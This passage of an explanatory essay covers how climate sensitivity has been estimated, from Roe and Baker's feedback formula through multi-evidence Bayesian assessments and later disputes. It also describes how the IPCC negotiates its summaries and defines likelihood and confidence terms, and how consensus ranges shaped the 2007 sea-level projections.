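The 1.2 is the warming in °C that a doubling of CO2 would cause without feedbacks, and f is the feedback factor. Each degree of warming causes changes that add a further f degrees, which in turn add f² degrees, and so on. If f is 0.5, the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 2, so feedbacks double the original warming. As f approaches 1, each round of warming is almost as large as the one before, and the total becomes very large.

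Climate models at the time had an average f of about 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The table shows how sensitivity changes as f moves away from the average in equal steps.

| Feedback factor f | Distance from average | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Two standard deviations below | 2.0 °C |
| 0.52 | One below | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 | Average | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 | One above | 5.5 °C |
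| 0.91 | Two above | 13.3 °C |

Going down two steps lowers sensitivity by less than 1.5 °C, but going up two steps raises it by almost 10 °C. So a scientist whose uncertainty about feedbacks is symmetric must have lopsided uncertainty about warming, with a long tail of high values. Roe and Baker showed that this formula reproduces the shape of many published estimates, which other researchers had reached by different methods.

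They concluded that reducing the uncertainty in individual processes would do little to reduce the uncertainty in sensitivity, so they did not expect the range to change much in the next IPCC report. That forecast held up in 2013, when the IPCC went back to a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted the long tail but called Roe and Baker's discouraging conclusion a mathematical artefact. Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty in feedbacks by the standard deviation, but had judged uncertainty in sensitivity largely by the chance that it lies between 4.5 and 8 °C. That chance is a poor measure of spread because it is zero when scientists know sensitivity exactly, rises as they become less certain, and then falls as the probability spreads out beyond 8 °C. Hannart and colleagues found that it stays at 18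 to 20 per cent while the standard deviation of f doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. They showed that, with an ordinary measure of spread, the uncertainty in sensitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f.

In their reply, *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, Roe and Armour (2011) conceded that better knowledge would narrow the range, but pointed out that it would also raise the most likely value, so the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C would fall more slowly than one might hope. They calculated that no realistic improvement would make the distribution symmetric, because the standard deviation of f would have to shrink about ten thousandfold.

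Hannart and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about research. In Roe and Baker's own model, halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C from about 26 to 10 per cent. Halving it would be difficult, but the gain would be large, even though the distribution would still have a longer tail on the upper side.

Another objection is that f may not be constant. Knutti and Hegerl note that treating it as constant is valid only for temperature changes of a few degrees, so the formula is least reliable in the tail, where Roe and Baker's argument matters most. The bell curve Roe and Baker assumed for f also gives a small probability to values above 1, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Armour estimated from published studies how much feedbacks might weaken as the planet warms, and found the effect too small to remove much of the asymmetry.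 Forster and colleagues later judged that feedbacks instead amplify warming more as the temperature rises.

The feedback estimate in the IPCC's 2021 report, converted into Roe and Baker's terms, has a centre of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, almost the same as the 2007 figures. The two standard deviations are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one measured disagreement between models and the later one is a judgement about all possible sources of error. But 14 years of research on feedbacks had not by itself removed the long tail. Roe and Armour had suggested that progress would probably have to come from combining different kinds of estimate, or from comparing models with observations in more geographical detail.

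### What each line of evidence rules out

The most thorough attempt to combine the evidence began in 2015 with a World Climate Research Programme workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues published the results in 2020 as *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Its 25 authors included specialists in clouds, recent warming and ancient climates, since few scientists fully understand more than one or two of these subjects.

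They first had to choose a quantity that all the evidence could help estimate. A simulated climate can take more than a thousand years to reach equilibrium, so they used "effective" sensitivity, which is based on the first 150 years after carbon dioxide is suddenly quadrupled in a model. The warming is extrapolated to the point where the energy budget would balance, then converted to the amount expected from a doubling. In long simulations, true equilibrium sensitivity averages about 6 per cent more than effective sensitivity, though the authors allowed for a difference of 20 per cent either way.

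The first line of evidence comes from studying the individual processes. Sherwood and colleagues divided the net feedback into six components, including water vapour, clouds and surface reflectivity, and estimated each from observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds. This is strong evidence against low values, because a sensitivity below 2 °C would require λ to be almost 2, which is above the range that Forster and colleagues later gave. The evidence against high values is much weaker, for the reason Roe and Baker described.

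The second line is the warming since the nineteenth century. The Earth has not yet reached equilibrium, so the calculation has to subtract the heat still going into the oceans:

ECS = F × T / (R − H)

T is the warming so far, R is the forcing so far from all causes, and H is the rate at which the oceans are taking up heat. Roe and Armour used 0.76 °C for T and 0.90 watts per square metre for R − H, with a standard deviation of 0.55 for R − H. These values give a central estimate for climate sensitivity of about 3.1 °C. If R − H is one standard deviation higher, sensitivity is 1.9 °C, and if it is one standard deviation lower, sensitivity is 8 °C. The spread comes from the same aerosol problem that makes greenhouse warming hard to isolate in fingerprinting studies. If aerosols have cancelled more of the greenhouse forcing, then a smaller net forcing produced the observed warming, and sensitivity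 must be higher.

Greenhouse gases have continued to accumulate since then, so aerosols are now a smaller part of the total forcing. The 2021 chapter gives a total forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48, a heat uptake of 0.79 watts per square metre, and human-caused warming of 1.29 °C since 1750. The same rough calculation with these figures gives a sensitivity of 2.6 °C, with a range of 1.9 to 4.3 °C from the uncertainty in forcing alone.

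That upper figure may be too low, because λ in the historical period may differ from λ in the long run. How much energy the planet sheds depends on where it has warmed as well as by how much, since clouds over different parts of the ocean respond differently. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. Sherwood and colleagues describe model results in which twentieth-century warming could have been fairly weak even with high sensitivity. Forster and colleagues concluded that the historical record firmly limits the low end of the range but, on its own, not the high end. In 2013, the IPCC had thought that it limited both.

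Past climates provide the third line of evidence. About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest part of the last ice age, the climate was stable for long enough to be near equilibrium. In a simple calculation by Schmidt and Rahmstorf, ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas levels and dust changed the energy balance by about 6.6 watts per square metre, and the planet was about 5.5 °C cooler than before industrialisation. That is about 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, or around 3 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with an error of about 1 °C either way. If sensitivity were 6 °C, the cooling should have been about twice as large as the evidence indicates, or the change in energy balance half as large.

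They used this to answer newspaper reports of a possible 11 °C of warming. The reports were based on climateprediction.net, an experiment in which researchers ran a climate model many times with different settings and found sensitivities from 2 to 11 °C. But the researchers had tested these versions only against the average present-day climate, which is an easier test than an ice age because a model can match it with almost any sensitivity.

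The comparison is still imperfect, because feedbacks may have had a different strength when ice sheets covered much of North America, and because estimates of ice age temperature come from indirect evidence such as the chemistry of sediments. After allowing for such differences, Sherwood and colleagues concluded that the ice age is strong evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, and the strongest from any of the three lines of evidence. They found a value below 2 °C hard to reconcile with any of the three.

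### How Bayes' rule combines the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence. One starts with a prior, the probability given to each possible value beforehand, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. For the three lines, Sherwood and colleagues give this approximation:

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(history | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

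The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "in proportion to". The first term already includes the prior.

The table uses invented figures to show the effect. In this example, sensitivity can only be 2, 3 or 5 °C, and each value is equally probable at the start. The first three rows show how well each value fits each line of evidence, where 1 is the best fit.

| | 2 °C | 3 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
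| Processes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Historical warming | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Past climates | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.072 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Final probability | 6% | 88% | 6% |

None of the three lines is decisive, and the historical evidence hardly distinguishes between the values. But multiplied together, they make both extremes unlikely. Estimates from different lines can also look very different without contradicting each other. Sherwood and colleagues point out that if one body of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, together they put it between 3 and 4 °C.

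Multiplying is valid only if the errors in the lines of evidence are independent. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of measuring water temperature with a thermometer that has a typical error of 2 °C. A second reading from a different kind of instrument reduces the typical error to 1.4 °C. A second reading from the same thermometer would repeat the first error and add nothing. If the second thermometer came from the same manufacturer, we would have to find out why that make goes wrong. In the invented example, if a shared mistake meant that past climates added nothing to the other two lines, the probability of 5 °C would rise from 6 to 23 per cent.

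The paper's baseline calculation assumed that the three lines of evidence were independent. There is a good case for this, since learning the true strength of twentieth-century aerosols would not change how anyone interprets ice age sediments. But the paper used climate models to help interpret all three lines, and warned that errors in doing so could reinforce each other.

The choice of prior also matters, because the evidence isn't strong enough to make it irrelevant. Whether a prior is neutral depends on which quantity it is meant to be neutral about. In their baseline, Sherwood and colleagues treated all values of each feedback as equally probable. This gives λ the same chance of being between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 1.5. With a forcing of 3.93, those intervals correspond to sensitivities of 3.9 to 7.9 °C and 2.6 to 3.9 °C. A scientist who instead treated all values of sensitivity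 as equally probable would, before looking at any evidence, give the 3.9 to 7.9 °C interval three times as much weight as the other.

The baseline result was a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. When the authors changed the prior and allowed for errors that are hard to quantify, the 66 per cent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 90 per cent range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C, although they advised more caution about the 90 per cent range. Most of the improvement on the Charney range is at the low end, since the top of the 66 per cent range is still 4.5 °C on the least favourable assumptions.

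### The IPCC's 2021 range and the models that ran too hot

Forster and colleagues took much the same approach in the IPCC report a year later. They added a fourth kind of evidence, "emergent constraints", relationships across climate models between sensitivity and something scientists can observe today. Sherwood and colleagues had left these out of their baseline, partly because they doubted that the constraints were independent. Besides its likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, the IPCC gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The process evidence alone had allowed values up to 7.7 °C, so the other lines of evidence removed much of the upper tail.

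The IPCC's range is similar to Sherwood and colleagues' baseline but does not independently confirm it, because Piers Forster and three of the chapter's lead authors had also worked on the 2020 assessment, and the underlying evidence was largely the same. The IPCC was virtually certain that sensitivity is above 1.5 °C, but it had only medium confidence in its upper bound of 5 °C and could not rule out higher values.

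Meanwhile, the newest generation of climate models, run for an international comparison called CMIP6, had a higher average sensitivity than the previous one and a wider spread than the IPCC's very likely range. Forster and colleagues traced the increase in some models to clouds outside the tropics. Modellers had corrected these clouds to agree better with satellite observations, and the corrected clouds amplified warming more. This improvement apparently made some models less realistic overall, since some of the most sensitive ones fitted recent warming and past climates less well than models within the very likely range.

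The IPCC treated the new models as one source of information among several, and based its range for future warming on all the evidence rather than on the raw spread of the models. In earlier decades it might have widened the range to cover them. It kept the hottest models, which it considered useful for exploring unlikely but very damaging outcomes. The IPCC also noted that some of the least sensitive models fitted past climates poorly.

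### What individual experts said

An assessed range is a collective judgement. To find out what individual scientists think, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from each person. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists for a study published in 1995. Most gave broad distributions that overlapped the IPCC's range at the time. One was confident that sensitivity was well below 1 °C, and his distribution was so narrow that it barely overlapped the others.

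Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, interviewed 14 climate scientists for a study published in 2010. All 14 named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperature. The IPCC had said in 2007 that sensitivity was likely to be between 2 and 4.5 °C, which left a probability of up to a third outside that range. If that remainder is split equally between the two ends, the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C is at most about 17 per cent. Ten of the scientists gave a higher probability than that. Because they had all read the same literature, their answers are a record of opinion rather than another line of evidence.

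### The dispute since 2021

Some researchers think the IPCC's best estimate is too high. Nicholas Lewis, an independent British researcher, reworked Sherwood and colleagues' analysis in a 2022 paper. He kept their equations but used a different statistical method, with priors set by a mathematical rule rather than chosen by the investigator. He also calculated some likelihoods differently and replaced several input values with ones he thought were better supported. His best estimate was about 2.2 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C.

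Lewis's rule for calculating priors removes one subjective choice, but he still had to decide which measurements to trust, including those of how much aerosols have cooled the planet and how cold the ice age was. His result shows that competent analysts can use the same equations and still differ by a degree, which is a reason to take Sherwood and colleagues' wider robustness range more seriously than their baseline range.

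James Hansen, whose early model had supplied the top of the Charney range, argues that the IPCC's estimate is too low. In 2025 he and his colleagues put sensitivity at 4.5 °C, give or take half a degree. They think aerosols have hidden more greenhouse warming than the IPCC assumes, and that the rapid warming after 2020, when new rules cut sulphur in ship fuel, has begun to reveal it. In the rough sum for historical warming, if feedbacks stay constant, a sensitivity of 4.5 °C needs a total forcing of about 1.9 watts per square metre instead of 2.7. Aerosol cooling would then have to be about 1.9 watts per square metre, above the IPCC's very likely range, which ends at 1.7. A strong pattern effect could reconcile 4.5 °C with historical warming without extra aerosol cooling.

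Critics have focused on the estimated effect of cleaner ship fuel. Hansen and colleagues put the forcing at about 0.5 watts per square metre, while several other groups have found less than half that. A few very warm years are also a short record from which to infer long-run climate sensitivity, because natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, affect temperatures too.

Two other recent studies challenge the low and high estimates. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with a sensitivity below about 2.5 °C fail to reproduce satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy it absorbs and emits, which has grown since 2001. This makes Lewis's estimate harder to defend. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues re-examined the last ice age and found that its ice sheets had concentrated the cooling in regions where feedbacks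 are stronger. The ice age therefore makes the climate look more sensitive than it is to carbon dioxide today. When they combined the corrected ice age evidence with the other lines of evidence, their best estimate was 2.9 °C and their 66 per cent range was 2.4 to 3.5 °C, which is harder to reconcile with Hansen's figure. Neither study is decisive, because the first depends on how well models simulate the satellite record and the second on reconstructions of where the ice age ocean was cold.

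None of these estimates casts doubt on the human cause of the warming. Even with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C, which the IPCC considers virtually certain to be too low, the human forcing up to 2019 would eventually warm the planet by about 1 °C. With Hansen's 4.5 °C, it would do so by about 3.1 °C. A higher sensitivity would also do little to increase the share of warming caused by the sun or volcanoes, because it would amplify their small influence along with that of greenhouse gases.

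## How the IPCC put agreement and uncertainty into one language

The IPCC has to report in the same document that the cause of warming is settled and that the amount is uncertain, and almost 200 governments have to agree to the summary. To do this, it uses rules for who may change a sentence and a vocabulary that gives words such as "likely" a fixed meaning.

*What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, 2024) explains that the IPCC's parent organisations told it what to assess but not how, so it had to work that out for itself. In its first years the panel followed the World Meteorological Organization's rules when in doubt, and by March 1991 it had rules of its own. The IPCC (2013) lists seven rounds of amendments to the version of these rules it adopted in 1999.

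### From the outline to the final draft

Governments decide whether to commission a report and when it is due. Experts and officials then meet to draft an outline, with chapter titles and short notes on each chapter's content, and governments approve it. *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a collection of studies edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), describes how delegates sometimes try to exclude a topic at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for example, have opposed references to "fossil fuel".

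Governments also nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group, a small committee of scientists, selects them. It has to balance scientific views, world regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, the bureau appoints lead authors to write the chapters, coordinating lead authors to run the chapter teams, and review editors to advise the teams on reviewers' comments.

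In De Pryck and Hulme's collection, the historian Paul Edwards, a lead author of the 2021 physical science report, describes the next steps. Each team quickly writes a rough draft that only other authors see. A fuller draft then goes out for expert review, which is open to almost anyone who can show a relevant qualification. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, this review normally lasts eight weeks and must last at least six. Governments join the review at the second draft. Their officials can comment on the same terms as other reviewers but cannot write any of the text.

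IPCC reviewers can ask for changes but, unlike a journal's reviewers, can't recommend rejection. The authors decide whether to make the changes, but they have to answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes both. The three working groups received 199,630 comments in the latest cycle. Edwards found the task overwhelming. His chapter was 100,000 words long and received thousands of comments, and the authors had already rewritten much of the draft by the time the comments on it arrived. He thought only one of the chapter's three review editors had been exceptionally diligent, but he still believed the review had greatly improved the chapter.

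### What governments can change

Governments accept the chapters as a whole. The IPCC (2018) defines acceptance as agreement, without line-by-line discussion, that the material is "comprehensive, objective and balanced". Governments approve only the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

A group of authors drafts the summary, governments comment on it in writing, and delegates and authors then meet for a week or two to settle the text. Delegates propose changes to each sentence, and the authors judge whether the new wording still matches the report's chapters. If a few delegations still object, they talk to the authors at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a separate meeting, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The meeting accepts a sentence when nobody asks to speak against it.

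Authors can usually block a change they consider wrong, because altering a finding without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. But they cannot make governments keep a sentence. If no wording satisfies everyone, a dissenting government can have its view recorded, or the delegates can agree to delete the passage. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign. So the sentences in the summary have the support of both scientists and governments, but the summary may omit others that the authors supported.

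### Madrid and the word "discernible"

In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary, the first to include a finding that humans were affecting the climate. Benjamin Santer, who had worked on the early fingerprinting studies, was the coordinating author of the chapter that supported this finding. Saudi Arabia and other oil-producing states wanted weaker wording. According to *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the scientists wanted to call the human influence "appreciable", and the panel's chair, Bert Bolin, proposed "discernible" instead.

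The approved text first stated that scientists had only a limited ability to quantify the human influence. "Nevertheless", it continued, the balance of evidence suggested a discernible one. Putting the doubt about the amount first made the statement about the cause sound less certain. Neither "discernible" nor "balance of evidence" had a defined meaning. Edwards reads the sentence as the IPCC's first acknowledgement that a human cause was more likely than not, but a delegate could have accepted it while putting the probability at 55 per cent or at 95. This vagueness probably made agreement easier, but it left readers unable to tell how sure the scientists were.

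After the meeting, Santer revised his chapter to include the agreed wording. The physicist Frederick Seitz and others then accused the IPCC of corrupting the peer review process. Edwards calls the charges demonstrably untrue, because the participating governments had agreed to the changes by consensus. But the dispute drew attention to a gap in the IPCC's rules, which did not make clear how the review process should end. The IPCC revised the rules in 1999 and created the post of review editor. It still allows changes needed to make an accepted chapter consistent with the summary, so negotiations between governments can change the text that the summary is supposed to condense.

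### Three attempts at a common vocabulary

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first general guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for its 2001 report. They asked authors to rate their confidence on a five-step scale that gave each step a probability range, with "high confidence" meaning 67 to 95 per cent. They also suggested phrases for the state of knowledge, such as "well established" and "speculative". The physical scientists adapted this advice into their own likelihood scale, and the group on cutting emissions did not adopt the guidance.

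For the 2007 report, the IPCC (2005) issued shorter guidance notes, which let each group choose among several approaches. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), which covers the fourth and fifth assessment reports, describes how the physical scientists mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts mixed likelihood and confidence. The two scales also overlapped, so readers had to learn two terms for almost the same number. In 2007 the physical science group had "very high confidence" that human activity had had a net warming effect, which meant a chance of at least nine in ten. It also found it "very likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, which meant a probability above 90 per cent.

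After errors in the IPCC's 2007 report came to light, the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and recommended that all three working groups describe how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed on it. By then the IPCC had brought together people from all three groups in California to work on a common approach. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010) came out of that work and defined separate uses for likelihood and confidence. The IPCC used it for its 2013 and 2021 reports.

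### Likelihood and confidence

A likelihood term gives the probability of an outcome. Authors can use one when a statistical analysis or a formal survey of expert views supports it. The IPCC's 2021 summary defines the terms as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
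| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges extend to 0 or 100 per cent, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". On the scale that the physical scientists used in 2001, by contrast, "likely" meant 66 to 90 per cent. Under the newer definition, "likely" sets only a minimum and does not rule out a probability of 95 per cent.

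A confidence term rates the basis for a finding. Authors first judge the evidence, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and call it limited, medium or robust. They then judge whether agreement is low, medium or high. Together these give a position on a grid:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Intermediate | Higher | Highest confidence |
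| **Medium agreement** | Lower | Intermediate | Higher |
| **Low agreement** | Lowest confidence | Lower | Intermediate |

The entries show only the direction in which confidence rises. Mastrandrea and colleagues did not assign one of the five confidence terms (very low, low, medium, high and very high) to each square, so two chapter teams could place findings in the same square and choose different terms. They also dropped the probabilities that earlier guidance had attached to confidence, which allows authors to have high confidence that something is improbable. In 2013, for instance, the IPCC had high confidence that a climate sensitivity below 1 °C was extremely unlikely.

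If authors give a likelihood without a confidence term, readers can assume confidence is high or very high. Authors can also state a finding as fact, without either term.

### Two findings on the same scales

The IPCC's finding on human causation rose from "likely" in 2001 to "extremely likely" in 2013. In those reports, the authors usually chose a weaker term than the probability calculated by regression would allow, in case the fingerprinting studies shared errors. In 2021 they stated the human cause as fact, without a likelihood term, but kept one for the amount of human-caused warming.

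The IPCC has never come close to stating its finding on climate sensitivity as fact. In 2013 it gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C with high confidence. It called a value below 1 °C extremely unlikely and, with medium confidence, a value above 6 °C very unlikely. "Extremely unlikely" means a probability of at most 5 per cent and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent, which leaves at least 85 per cent for values between 1 and 6 °C.

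But the 2013 report gave no best estimate within the range, explaining in a footnote that different lines of evidence and different studies did not agree on one. Climate models averaged a little over 3 °C, while several new studies of warming since the nineteenth century gave about 2 °C. A compromise of 2.5 °C would have looked like a value that the evidence favoured, when it was only the midpoint between two groups of studies. The IPCC could still have high confidence in the range because it was wide enough to include both groups' results.

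The omission gave readers information that the range alone did not. Two groups of scientists who agree on a best estimate of 3 °C but have wide margins of error could produce the same range as two groups that favour 2 °C and 4 °C. In the second case, at least one group has probably made a mistake that further research might find. Research on the pattern effect later helped explain why studies of historical warming had given such low values. By 2021 the central estimates from all lines of evidence lay between about 2.4 and 3.5 °C, and the IPCC restored a best estimate of 3 °C.

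Each finding in the 2021 summary has its own label, so readers have no reason to take doubt about sensitivity as doubt about the human cause. In 1995, the IPCC had linked its statements about the cause and the amount with "nevertheless". The labels don't strengthen the evidence, but they let the IPCC give a wide range for sensitivity without softening its statement that humans caused the warming. The IPCC can also state the cause as fact without seeming to claim that it knows the amount equally well.

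### Bargaining with defined terms

Giving terms fixed meanings changed the arguments at approval sessions but did not end them. In another chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's collection, the anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly describes how Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected in 2021 to words outside the official scales. Its delegates preferred "main" to "dominant" for the human contribution, for example, because "dominant" was not a calibrated term. O'Reilly thinks they made such demands partly to slow the meeting and to raise doubts about statements that were hard to put into numbers.

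The argument over "unequivocal" was partly about what the word would apply to. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, one of the group's two chairs, told delegates that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The compromise kept "unequivocal" but made the sentence more precise, saying that humans had warmed "the atmosphere, ocean and land" instead of "the climate system", because the evidence was unequivocal for those three.

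German delegates pushed the other way, asking why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface, rather than stating it as fact. The authors kept the wording because natural variability could temporarily hide the difference, especially in the near term or if there was little further warming. In Madrid, delegates had needed an adjective that everyone could tolerate. Once the terms were defined, the authors could answer both sides by pointing to the evidence for a particular probability.

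### How authors and readers apply the terms

Katharine Mach and colleagues, several of whom had helped to run IPCC assessments, compared the 2007 report with the one completed in 2014. They found that authors of the later report used the calibrated terms more often and used a wider variety of them. Scott Janzwood found a further increase in the special reports that followed. One author told him that having to consider confidence levels when moving a statement into the summary was a "reality check". But Janzwood also found that authors might leave out a finding because they expected a fight over it at the approval session, so more frequent use of the terms doesn't by itself show that authors are reporting uncertainty more fully.

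Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues, in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines about how they understood the terms. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than other authors and followed it more often. Evidence influenced authors' confidence ratings more than agreement did, although the grid treats the two alike. The probabilities they assigned to the likelihood terms only partly matched the official ranges. If authors interpret the scale differently, the same word may mean different things in different chapters.

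Readers outside the IPCC understand the terms less well. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities they thought were intended. People tended to choose probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC meant, so they read "very likely" as less likely than it is and "very unlikely" as more likely. This makes well-supported findings, such as the human cause of warming, sound more doubtful than they are.

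Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)", brought readers' answers closer to the official meanings. This change would be easy to make, but the 2021 summary still gives the probabilities in a footnote. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, see a deeper problem, which is that uncertainty can come from incomplete understanding, errors in models or measurements, or disagreement between experts, and it is hard to express all of these in a single language.

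### How confidence and likelihood combine

Philosophers have asked how to read a sentence that has both a confidence and a likelihood label. In *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, Jebeile and Drouet (2014) point out that the panel's authors have to combine assessments of different kinds of uncertainty. In 2013, for example, the IPCC stated with medium confidence that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period in the northern hemisphere for 1,400 years. A reader might want to lower the 66 per cent minimum for "likely" because confidence is only medium, but confidence no longer has a number attached, so the reader can't calculate how far to lower it.

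Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed a solution in 2017, in which the same evidence can support a narrow range of probabilities with lower confidence and a wider range with higher confidence. The IPCC might, for instance, have had medium confidence that the 1,400-year finding was likely and high confidence that it was more likely than not, which requires only a probability above 50 per cent. The authors Kause and colleagues surveyed seem to think similarly, since they gave wider probability intervals for a likelihood term when it came with medium rather than high confidence.

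Under this proposal, scientists would report several ranges, each with its own level of confidence. Policymakers would decide how much confidence a decision needs, because that depends on how much is at stake, which is a question of values. A town choosing when to repaint a pier could act on a narrow range in which scientists have medium confidence. A government building a sea wall to protect millions of people should want high confidence, and would have to accept a wider range to get it.

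The 2021 finding on climate sensitivity gives only part of the information the proposal calls for. The IPCC had high confidence in the lower bound of its very likely range, 2 °C, and medium confidence in the upper bound, 5 °C. A government that needed high confidence in the upper bound of a 90 per cent range would have to use a value above 5 °C, which the IPCC did not provide. The IPCC could have added a second, wider range, but the people in Budescu's surveys already had trouble understanding a single likelihood term.

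## What the consensus range hid, and how it was used in politics

The climate sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C lasted so long that researchers began to study the range itself. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs, a Dutch researcher who studies how scientists advise governments, published an analysis of it with three colleagues. They called the range an "anchoring device". The numbers had stayed the same for two decades while the science behind them changed greatly, and they thought scientists had kept the numbers fixed partly by letting the meaning of the range shift.

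The range had the same numbers in 1990 as in 1979, but its meaning had changed. In 1979 it was a judgement about the likely error in a handful of model runs. By 1990 there were many more models, with sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the IPCC decided that these results did not justify changing the accepted range. The range therefore no longer covered all the models, and had become a judgement about the true value, with no stated probability.

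### How a fixed range helped scientists and governments work together

Lahn explains in *Boundary Objects* that climate sensitivity worked as a boundary object, something different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. Modellers first used it as a test for comparing models, whereas governments took it to be a measurable property of the planet. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, made the range one of his main messages to governments in Berlin in 1995, at the first conference held under the UN climate treaty. Because the range was stable, modellers could keep arguing about clouds without disrupting the negotiations, and delegates didn't have to follow those arguments. Governments' interest in the number also gave researchers a new reason to try to narrow the range.

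Lahn describes a similar history for global warming potentials, which convert an amount of a gas such as methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The result depends heavily on how many years of warming one counts. In 1990 the IPCC offered figures for three periods "as candidates for discussion". Negotiators soon treated the figures as a fixed exchange rate, and governments later used them in emissions targets and carbon trading.

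Later changes to the sensitivity range support only part of the anchoring argument. The IPCC moved the lower end in 2007 and again in 2013, then changed both ends in 2021, without any obvious effect on the climate negotiations, which suggests that cooperation did not depend on the range staying fixed. By then governments had a different number to work with, a limit of 2 °C of warming, which the European Union had adopted in 1996 and the parties to the UN treaty adopted in 2010. According to Lahn, the public often regards this limit as a scientific finding, while the scientific literature usually treats it as a political choice.

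The upper end of the range is better evidence of anchoring, since it stayed at 4.5 °C from 1979 to 2013. *Climate change and the Precautionary Principle* (van der Sluijs and Turkenburg, 2006) cites a comparison of eight studies that tried to put probabilities on sensitivity. Their 95th percentiles ranged from about 5 to 9 °C, and their central values from 2 to 6 °C. The IPCC's published ranges did not reflect this spread.

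But the IPCC may have been right not to widen its range. When researchers later combined the lines of evidence, the upper end of the likely range fell to 4 °C. The IPCC's attachment to a familiar number may have stopped it from overreacting to studies that used only part of the evidence.

### The missing ice in the 2007 sea level projections

A more serious charge is that consensus numbers distract from extreme outcomes. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had focused attention on expected outcomes, which then became fixed in policymakers' minds. They wrote that governments now accepted the basic science and needed to know about the possibilities that a consensus might leave out.

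Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It did not allow for faster ice flow in Greenland and West Antarctica, even though satellites and field teams had recently observed it.

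The excerpts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* explain why this mattered. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, floating beside the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Ice sheet models could reproduce neither the break-up nor its effect on the glaciers. Larger shelves further south hold back the West Antarctic ice sheet, which contains enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m. Scientists had therefore learned that their models lacked an important process, yet the 2007 summary gave a narrower range than the 2001 report, with a lower top.

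Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008), in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, called these criticisms misleading. They had worked on the 2007 report and pointed to the fairly clear warnings in its summary. A note on the table said the figures excluded rapid changes in ice flow. The text added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the extra ice loss grew in step with temperature, and that still larger values were possible.

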